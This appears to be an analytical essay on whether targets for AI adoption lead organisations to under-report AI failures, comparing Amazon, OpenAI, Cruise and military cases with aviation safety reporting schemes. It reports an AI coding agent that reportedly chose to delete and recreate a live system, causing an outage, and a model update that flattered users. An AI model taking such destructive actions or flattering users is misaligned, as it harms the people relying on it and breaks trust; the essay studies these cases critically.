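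The threat of dismissal also appears to affect what workers report. *Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used Austrian records of male blue-collar workers from 2000 to 2006. Workers who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. When dismissals at a firm seemed likely, workers reported fewer moderate accidents but not fewer severe ones. Some employers may have dismissed workers for the injury rather than for reporting it. Still, if fear affected reporting, we would expect this difference between moderate and severe accidents, because severe injuries are hard to hide.

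Two of the same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern across OECD countries. Non-fatal accident rates fell when unemployment rose, but the rates of fatal accidents, which are always reported, did not seem to vary with unemployment. A safety officer could likewise check whether reports of an AI tool's minor errors fall while failures that nobody can hide continue at the old rate.

In the best-known study of this problem, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors, but her prediction turned out to be wrong. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 article, the study covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators identified drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential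 reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their units.

Across the eight units, the detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and it was higher where staff rated their nurse manager more highly. Its correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the units in the same order. The pattern remained when Edmondson allowed for how sick each unit's patients were.

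She concluded that staff in the well-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while those that chart review also found correlated at 0.31. If the well-led units had simply made more mistakes, the two correlations should have been about equally strong.

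With only eight units, the gap between those two correlations could still be due to chance. The survey's measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with the error rate, 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that became known. So the study supports her interpretation fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the open units were safer. *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses*, a later conference study, also found that nurses reported more errors when they felt safe to speak and their manager included them.

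The differences arose among units of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson calls the effect "very much a local phenomenon" that depends on particular doctors and nurse managers. One nurse from a more punitive unit recalled, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Two teams under the same adoption-speed scorecard could therefore respond differently, and the team that reports more failures might be better run.

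### How speed could improve reporting

Defenders of fast adoption can reply that the argument so far treats the number of people who see a failure as fixed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000. Ten testers who each ask 100 questions a day will get one about every ten days, while 100,000 users who each ask ten questions a day will get about 100 on the first day.

A team would then find it much harder to keep the fault quiet. If *n* people notice it and each independently has a chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

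1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Even if only half of those 100 users notice, and each has just a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 92%. That puts *d* at around 0.9 for the developer who saw the fault first. Staying silent would be a poor choice even with a speed reward of 10, since 0.9 × 60 = 54 is far more than 20.

Speed can also make it easier to report faults. A team that can release a repair in a day loses only a day by admitting a fault. A team with two releases a year might have to leave a known fault in place for months, so its leader may well prefer not to have it on record.

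People may also gain something by reporting. In Boone and colleagues' model, a worker who reports an accident gets a safer workplace, unless the firm has to cut staff and dismisses that worker. Their example is a nurse who reports that she hurt her back lifting patients and is then given a colleague to help her. An AI team that reports a failure might similarly get more engineers or better test data. If superiors judge the team on what it learns, a well-explained failure also counts as an achievement. Hegseth's emphasis on "learning speed" could encourage reporting in this way if the monthly scores reflected it.

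Some evidence from regulation suggests that organizations can benefit from reporting their own failures. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that voluntarily disclosed violations. Firms that disclosed and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, since better-managed firms may have been more likely to come forward. The study did not examine fast deployment, but it is evidence against the idea that a frank report always brings more scrutiny.

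This argument is probably right for many faults. But users discover a dangerous answer by receiving it, so some may be harmed before anyone reports it. The calculation also assumes that users decide independently whether to report, but a whole unit may share a commander who dislikes bad news. And if every report goes only to the team that built the tool, outsiders may be no more likely to see 50 reports than one.

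### When each side is right

Let *g* be what a person gains by reporting a failure. The full condition for a report is then:

*d* × (*L* + *V*) + *g* > *c* + *V*

With *L* at 50 and both *c* and *V* at 10, the right side is 20. If *d* is 0.3, the person reports as long as *g* is more than 2, which a little credit for learning might provide. If *d* is 0.1, *g* has to be more than 14, and praise from a superior is unlikely to be enough. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the size of *d* and *g*, and both will differ from one tool to another.

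A reward for speed may lead to more failure reports, including some about faults that slow testing would have missed, when users can recognise a bad answer and tell someone outside the team, and when the team can pause a release to fix it without losing its place in the ranking. It also helps if the work of deploying quickly produces the records that investigators need.

Critics are right that rewarding speed can distort failure reports when only the developers can see the fault, when reporting it would cost the team money, or when deadlines leave no time to find out what went wrong. A tool that invents plausible supply figures is a good example of the first case, because a user may never learn that the figures were false.

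The same tool can have both kinds of fault. If a crash locks out a thousand users, the project leader's superiors will hear about it within the hour, so the leader might as well report it. The same leader may not report a subtle error that two engineers noticed in the logs, much as the Austrian workers kept reporting severe injuries but not always moderate ones.

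## Is there evidence that this is happening with AI?

There is good evidence that employees inflate their AI usage figures when employers rank them, but much less that targets for AI use make people hide failures. Amazon is the closest case so far, because it set such a target, tracked it closely, and then argued publicly over whether its AI tools had caused its outages.

### Amazon's December outage

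Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, in July 2025. Its leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation.

In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the events told the newspaper that Kiro opted to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tool had the same permissions as the engineers who ran it. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but this time it did not. The newspaper's sources also described another outage,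 involving Amazon's Q Developer tool. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputed most of this. It told the newspaper that the cause was "user error, not AI error", and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. In a statement on its own site, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual change. It also said that the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

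Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the denial may not rule out an incident that customers never saw.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Kiro could not have deleted anything important with narrower permissions, but a more cautious agent would have done no harm that day even with the broad ones. Calling the outage "user error" leaves out the agent's behavior. If the four sources described the deletion correctly, it was a model failure no matter who set the permissions.

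Amazon acknowledged the outage in an internal post-mortem, made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. A count of outages would therefore include this one, though a count of AI failures might not.

Amazon's public label for the December outage matters because the company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes with AI and 1,000 without it, and that 15 of the AI-assisted changes and 10 of the others cause outages. If reviewers attribute eight of the 15 to user error and leave them out of the AI tally, AI appears to have caused only seven outages and looks safer than working by hand, even though every outage was recorded. Amazon may have made the comparison properly, but its label for the December outage is a reason to ask how it counted such cases.

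### An edited briefing note

On 10 March 2026, Amazon's retail technology staff met to discuss problems with its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that there had been four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which locked customers out of checkout, account details and prices for six hours. Amazon says the meeting was a routine weekly review.

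A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. Before the meeting, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes. Roytburg credits the Financial Times, which saw both versions, with discovering the deletion, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits CNBC. Neither writer says who deleted the reference or why.

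Amazon replied that the week's outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the one case involving AI tools, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

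If Amazon is right, the first draft may have overstated AI's role, and whoever cut the phrase may have been correcting a mistake. But the reply covers one week of outages, while the note described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025. The reply and the note could both be accurate, so the deletion may have removed something true.

In its public reply, Amazon also describes a model failure without calling it one. By the company's own account, the one incident involving AI occurred after an AI tool gave wrong advice and an engineer acted on it. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because the real fault lay in systems that let a user's error spread too far. Better containment would have limited the damage, as it would in almost any outage.

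The Amazon engineers who had to fix the problem probably heard about it despite the edit. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, acknowledged in a note to staff that safeguards for generative AI were incomplete, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The deletion would do more harm a year later, if an analyst searched the final documents for incidents involving AI and missed this one.

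Outside trackers can make the opposite mistake. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages in the online store and AWS to poorly reviewed AI-generated code. Amazon says the March incidents involved neither AI-written code nor AWS. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. A researcher counting AI failures at Amazon would get different totals depending on whether they used the company's statements, the first draft of the note or the OECD's monitor.

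### Did the target cause any of this?

The Amazon case shows a dispute over how to classify failures, but it doesn't show that the 80% target caused the outages, the edit or the public denials. Engineers might have given Kiro the December job without any target. Amazon also sells Kiro by subscription, so it had a commercial reason to defend the tool's reputation even if it had never asked its staff to use it. To show that the target was responsible, an investigator would need something like a message linking the deletion to adoption figures, or a comparison with teams that had no target.

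The target could have affected reporting in a less deliberate way. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Engineers who don't review code can't report the errors a review would have found. This is one person's impression, but it fits the theory that rewards for measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work.

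David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code-review company, made a similar point to Nolan. He said companies can easily measure how much more code they produce with AI, but not what happens to it afterwards. In December 2025 his company examined 470 open-source code changes and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those AI wrote as in the others. That is some evidence against Amazon's view that AI tools are no more prone to mistakes. However, CodeRabbit profits from worry about bad code, an issue in a review is much less serious than an outage, and coding tools have improved since then.

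### Employees who inflate their usage

The evidence on usage figures is more direct, because some employees have admitted to inflating them. Companies often measure AI use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a May 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts and climb a leaderboard. This practice is known as "tokenmaxxing".

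Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the newspaper they thought managers watched the counts anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. The Army gave its commanders a similar assurance about readiness reports, and either assurance may be hard to believe when the boss can see the numbers.

A Microsoft engineer admitted to the same habit in The Pragmatic Engineer's *'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend*. The engineer wanted only to avoid being seen near the bottom of the leaderboard, much like the company commander who feared reporting 85% when everyone else claimed 100%. Some of Microsoft's vice presidents ranked among the top 20 users, although they spent most of the day in meetings and rarely wrote code. They may have found good uses for AI outside coding or wanted to set an example.

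High usage can reflect useful work as well as padding. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. An AI agent can use millions of tokens on a useful job, so the total is weak evidence of how much of the work was worthwhile. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive. But that estimate, like the praise for GenAI.mil's report to Congress, comes from someone who wants people to use AI.

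Employers have reasons to push workers to use AI. The reports from Amazon worried Gil Luria, a technology analyst, but he told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. The trade publication HRD reports that 59% of executives say they would replace workers who resist AI. It attributes inflated figures for AI use to weekly targets, visible leaderboards and mixed signals about performance reviews. SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, describes AI costs that rose without a matching gain in business value.

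These accounts rely on interviews, so they show that some people pad their usage but not how many. The HRD figure measures what executives say they would do, so it is evidence of the pressure but not of padding.

Padded usage can also make a tool look more reliable than it is, even if people report every failure. Suppose people use a tool for 1,000 real tasks and it fails on 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%. If they then add 1,000 trivial tasks that never go wrong, the rate falls to 1% even though the tool hasn't improved.

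People who run pointless queries to pad their token counts don't necessarily hide failures too. An engineer may think token counts are silly but still take outages seriously. But the padding shows that a ranking can change what people put on record, even after their employer has promised not to hold the ranking against them.

### A warning that lost to the metrics

Good metrics may also outweigh the concerns people report. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered users and could encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

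OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, so the testers had no figures to support their impression. The company released the new version because of the good test and trial results, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

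OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers, and it thought this might have made the model more agreeable. Users can rate a model highly because it flatters them, so their approval is a poor check on flattery.

The testers spoke up, so this was not under-reporting, and OpenAI did not say that an adoption target had influenced the release. The case is relevant to scorecards because it shows how a company can give a number more weight than a vague but correct warning, even one it had asked for. OpenAI said it would in future block a launch over such concerns even when user trials looked good. Without that commitment, testers might reasonably have wondered whether it was worth speaking up again.

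### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete account of a serious crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company met regulators. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and the company's first written report to the federal road safety agency left it out. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million civil penalty. Two months later it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

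The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Staff had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. They meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, but a bad internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The lawyers did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone.

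Cruise paid for the review, so readers may want to treat that last finding with some caution. But the explanation is plausible. A company worried about its reputation can leave out the worst fact simply because it is busy defending itself on another point, even if it has no deployment target. The Cruise case is therefore good evidence that companies sometimes under-report AI failures, but weak evidence about the effect of scorecards.

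### Failures of military AI

The US military has also had at least one alarming failure. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

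Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), a summary of the CNN story, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that may have made the finding look more trustworthy.

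Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of an intelligence report that one source said had "almost started a war". According to CNN, armed personnel were preparing to board a ship and aircraft were already in the air before officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to produce it.

The military caught this error itself, which counts in its favour, but very late. We don't know whether anyone then wrote a failure report. The public learned of the episode months later from four anonymous sources, and the story is only as reliable as they are. The command and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying.

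The sources did not name the chatbot, so it would be a mistake to count this as a failure of GenAI.mil. The analyst's chatbot drew on secret intelligence, whereas *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil's version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. If each part also keeps its own records, nobody may be able to count the failures across the government.

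A missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab in late February is harder to classify. The US military was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that included Anthropic's model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators traced the error mainly to old American databases that still listed the building as part of a naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the tool they used wasn't linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders.

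The published account doesn't establish that Maven suggested the school as a target. If Maven did, its answer was wrong and disastrous, even though it may have processed its data correctly. A count of model failures should include such a case, with a note that the fault lay in the data. The account does show that someone can report a problem years in advance without any effect. An adoption-speed scorecard can't have caused that, because the Pentagon didn't introduce one until 2026.

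In September 2026, three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both cases. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their concern that agencies had "prioritized acceleration of AI capability adoption" over governance. They also wanted investigators to check for other significant, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting. The senators belong to the opposition and relied on press reports, so their letter is not evidence that undisclosed failures exist. But inspectors general can read internal records, so their findings could provide much better evidence than anonymous sources do.

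Some officials speak frankly about what AI can't do, despite the pressure to adopt it. At a conference in November 2026, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, praised automated target recognition but said that automated analysis of intelligence is continuously overpromised and "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). Still, it is easier to say that a kind of technology has limits than to report that your own project's tool gave a commander a false answer.

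The Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports, and its operational testing office has lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The reports covered weapons in general and were not a record of AI failures, but without them the public depends more on what military programmes choose to disclose about themselves.

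### What a decisive study would need

None of these cases includes a comparison of failure reporting before and after an adoption target was set, so they can't settle whether targets suppress reports. A study making that comparison would need to estimate how many failures occurred, not just count how many were reported.

Researchers could get that estimate from the tool's logs. They would draw a random sample of its outputs and have outside experts check each one. If one output in 50 is wrong, they would need to check about 5,000 to find 100 failures. They would then look up how many of those failures anyone had reported. They would do this before and after the target took effect, both in teams that had the target and in similar teams that did not. These figures are illustrative:

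| Teams | Failures found before | Reported | Failures found after | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a target | 100 | 60 (60%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| Without a target | 100 | 58 (58%) | 110 | 66 (60%) |

The effect of the target is the change in the teams that had it, minus the change in the teams that did not:

(40 − 60) − (60 − 58) = −22 percentage points

Even with this many failures, the result would be imprecise. If the failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −40 to −4 points. Failures within one team tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty would be larger. Researchers would want several hundred failures from many teams.

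They would also have to separate silence from ignorance. If *F* is the number of failures, *N* the number that users noticed and *R* the number they reported, then:

*R*/*F* = (*N*/*F*) × (*R*/*N*)

Confidential interviews could provide an estimate of *N*. Suppose users in the teams with a target noticed 70 of the 100 failures before the target was set and 90 of the 150 after. The share they noticed would have fallen from 70% to 60%, and the share of noticed failures they reported would have fallen from 86% to 67%. The target would have made people both less attentive and less willing to report. If only the share they noticed had fallen, users would need more time to check outputs, and protecting reporters would do little to help.

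The Amazon dispute suggests further precautions. Reviewers should decide whether AI contributed to a failure without knowing which teams had an adoption target, and they should be able to choose more than one cause. They should see every version of an incident document, including drafts. They should also remove trivial tasks from the usage figures, because these inflate the figures and make the tool look safer than it is.

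Employers often introduce targets alongside a new model, new training or a reorganisation, any of which could change reporting by itself. The best way to isolate the target's effect is to introduce it in stages and choose at random which teams get it first. An employer that has already given everyone a target could suspend it for some teams, also chosen at random.

Amazon probably has much of the necessary data, since it tracks the use of its tools and writes up its errors. A before-and-after comparison would be harder for the Pentagon, because GenAI.mil had been open for only about a month when Hegseth signed his memorandum. Any records from before the scorecard come from a short period when the platform had few users and most were new to it. The CDAO could instead stop scoring usage in some randomly chosen commands for six months and see whether people there started reporting more of the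 failures that independent reviewers found in the logs.

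## What has kept self-assessments candid?

Pilots, air traffic controllers and soldiers also have reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes, and their organisations have spent decades trying to change that. Some use protected reporting, which shields reporters from punishment or withholds their names. Others rely on an independent check, which is an inspection, test or audit by people whose standing does not depend on the result. In the earlier inequality, protected reporting reduces what people stand to lose by speaking up, and an independent check raises the chance that a failure will come out anyway.

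### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at all the other airlines.

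The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a national reporting programme the following spring. The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the programme (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

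Suppose a pilot takes a wrong turn in the dark and taxis across a runway without permission. The pilot reports this on a form with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they have a good chance of telling whether a sign was confusing or the pilot was careless. If the sign could mislead others, they can send the airport and the FAA an alert that names nobody. If a controller has reported the same event, they combine the two reports into one record. They may also phone the pilot to clear up a detail.

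NASA then removes anything that could identify the pilot and sends back the strip without keeping a copy. Analysts code the most useful reports for a public database, and NASA destroys the paper and electronic originals. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, but the pilot doesn't have to rely entirely on that promise, because NASA soon has no record that identifies the pilot.

According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA can't use a report to NASA against the pilot unless it concerns a crime or an accident, and NASA passes on those reports with the name attached. If the FAA learns of the wrong turn from somebody else, such as a controller, it may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions. The error must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot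 is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must also have reported to NASA within 10 days of the error or of becoming aware of it, with the returned strip as proof.

The waiver most helps people who think somebody saw them. If a pilot expects a 30% chance that the FAA will find out and suspend the licence for 60 days, reporting cuts the expected suspension from 18 days to none. A pilot who is sure nobody noticed gains nothing from the waiver, so the only reasons left to report are a sense of duty or a wish to warn others about the sign.

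NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days, 8,841 a month in 2023, and generally more than 10,000 a month by April 2026. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots but only 260 from mechanics.

Most reports no longer go to NASA first, so this growth doesn't necessarily reflect greater trust in NASA. In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* for the White House budget office put the expected volume at 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100 (85%) from their own reporting systems. Electronic forwarding has therefore raised the count without necessarily making anyone more candid. The forwarded reports also show that many airline staff are willing to tell their own employer about an error, which NASA's independence can't fully explain.

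Nobody knows how many errors pilots leave unreported. The best evidence for the reporting system is that people have used it voluntarily for 50 years and have sent in over 2.3 million reports. The FAA also states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. This is good evidence of trust, but it doesn't show how much more candid the system makes pilots.

### Denmark's law of 2001

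Denmark offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports from pilots and others, which damaged trust. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. Controllers were also keeping quiet about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because they feared punishment, especially when they were partly at fault.

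In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained the problem on prime-time television. Parliament took an interest and unanimously changed the law in 2001. Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports must now report safety incidents or risk a fine. In return, a person who reports within 72 hours gets immunity from prosecution and discipline for the incident. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety reference, lists accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse as exceptions. Reports are confidential, and anyone who breaches that confidentiality commits an offence.

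At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, the supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators give a reporter's name to management only if the report reveals gross negligence, substance abuse or a loss of competence. Naviair can then retrain the controller or take them off some duties. It does not intend this as a punishment, but it may feel much like one to a controller who loves the job.

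The law also makes it riskier for controllers to stay silent. If a controller lets two aircraft get too close, the pilots must report it too. Their reports cannot incriminate a controller who has reported the same event, but a controller who stays silent has no such protection. The event will go unreported only if both flight crews also break the law.

| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Change |
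|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year | About 65 times as many |
| Losses of separation | 15 in the previous year | 40–50 in the first year | About three times as many |
| Flight reports, mostly from pilots | No count published | No comparable count published | Up by more than 75% |

The controllers' figures come from the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of airlines, unions and regulators. Comparing the 15 reports before the Danish law with the 980 after it is probably unfair. The guide gives 15 as both the previous year's total and the number of losses of separation, which suggests that controllers had previously reported little else. The 980 include many minor faults and deviations that controllers had to report under the new rules.

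The threefold rise in losses of separation is better evidence, because both counts are of the same kind of event. Flying over Denmark is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous within a year, so most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting what they would once have hidden. The numbers are small, though, and come from the company that runs the system.

The third row is from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper the Danish government gave to an international conference. The paper also gives a total of 3,617 reports for 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, were on air traffic control, so Naviair's figure of 980 for a slightly different period is plausible.

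Some of the rise in pilots' reports may have been a recovery from the drop after the 1997 scandal. If reports were still at half the 1996 level just before the law, a 75% increase would have brought them to about 88% of that level. The government gives no yearly figures to confirm this. But the pattern supports the case for confidentiality, since reporting fell when officials exposed the reports and rose again once the law protected them.

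Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where police prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The Dutch air traffic agency linked the case to a fall in incident reports, which Flight International took as a sign that controllers had learned to keep quiet. Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in every system that moved to confidentiality, and that they fell sharply or even stopped when something such as a court case threatened to expose the people who had sent them. However, their evidence includes an account of the Danish system, so their conclusion is not entirely independent of it.

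The Danish law combined a duty to report with immunity, so the figures can't show which mattered more. Naviair also held briefings for its controllers, let them report from any computer and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists. A country that copied only the immunity might get a smaller increase in reports.

Reports kept coming after the novelty had passed. By March 2007 the authority had received 20,722, an average of 308 a month. It is harder to tell whether flying became safer. Reported runway incursions by private aircraft, meaning entries onto a runway without permission, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003 and then fell to nine in 2006. The authority had begun a campaign against incursions in autumn 2002, and Christensen sees a gradual improvement. The campaign may first have made pilots more willing to report incursions and then taught them to avoid them.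 But reports may also have fallen because pilots grew tired of making them, which can't be ruled out from the number of reports alone.

### Where immunity should end

All these schemes must decide which mistakes deserve protection. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, the psychologist James Reason criticises "no-blame" cultures for ignoring people who wilfully and repeatedly do dangerous things. He estimates that only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are blameworthy. If so, an organisation can promise immunity for the great majority of errors and still punish the rest.

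The wording of the exception matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to report. New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to punish only recklessness, but the country's law also made carelessness an offence. Officials believed this made many people in aviation hesitate to report. Alaska Airlines offered its staff immunity, with exceptions. One exception was for "a series of errors" that showed a lack of care, and the airline defined a series as "anything over one". Managers could be more lenient, but an employee who had already admitted one error might still be reluctant to report another.

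### Two investigations of the same crash

After a serious crash, the US Air Force holds two investigations, which the U.S. Department of Justice described in a brief to the Supreme Court. A safety board tries to find the cause quickly to prevent similar crashes. A separate legal investigation, called the collateral investigation, gathers evidence for discipline, claims and lawsuits. The legal investigators tell witnesses their rights and take their testimony under oath. The safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and it does not share their confidential statements with the legal investigators.

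Suppose a mechanic tells the safety board, "I signed for that bolt without checking it." The board can warn other squadrons to check their bolts the same afternoon. It withholds the confession from the legal investigators but gives them the maintenance records, other facts and the mechanic's name, so they can question the mechanic themselves.

The promise is narrow. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Ground Mishap Investigation Course* teaches investigators that they must make it explicitly, document it every time, and offer it only when they need it to get a witness's frank cooperation, not routinely to all witnesses. It covers what the witness tells the safety investigator, but not the same information if the witness repeats it to anyone else, such as a friend in the canteen.

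Courts have upheld these promises of confidentiality since the D.C. Circuit's *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). Jack Machin, the only survivor of a 1956 B-25 bomber crash, sued and tried to get the Air Force's reports on the crash. The Air Force's inspector general replied that safety investigators couldn't force anyone to testify, so they depended on promises of confidentiality. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the confidential statements were privileged, meaning a party to a lawsuit cannot demand them.

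In a 1984 case involving Weber Aircraft, the U.S. Supreme Court also blocked access to the statements through the Freedom of Information Act. An Air Force captain named Hoover had sued companies responsible for his plane's ejection equipment, and two of the defendants asked for every report on the accident. The Air Force released the whole legal investigation and some factual parts of the safety investigation, but not the confidential statements. The court ruled that the companies could not use the Act to get material they could not get in the lawsuit itself.

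The privilege does not cover everything a safety board produces. The D.C. Circuit's *Badhwar v. United States Department of the Air Force* recounts a lower court's 1985 ruling that the armed services could withhold confidential statements and advice that came before a decision, but had to disclose any final decisions.

People harmed by a crash can object to this because the frankest account of what went wrong may be one they can never read. A survivor such as Machin may need it to prove who was at fault, and relatives or members of Congress may want to know whether a commander ignored a warning. The Air Force can reduce the problem by helping them find the witnesses, as it did in the Eighth Circuit case *Brockway v. Department of the Air Force* (1975), where it withheld the statements but gave the plaintiff the witnesses' names and addresses. But a witness may remember less by then, or may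 say less to someone who is suing.

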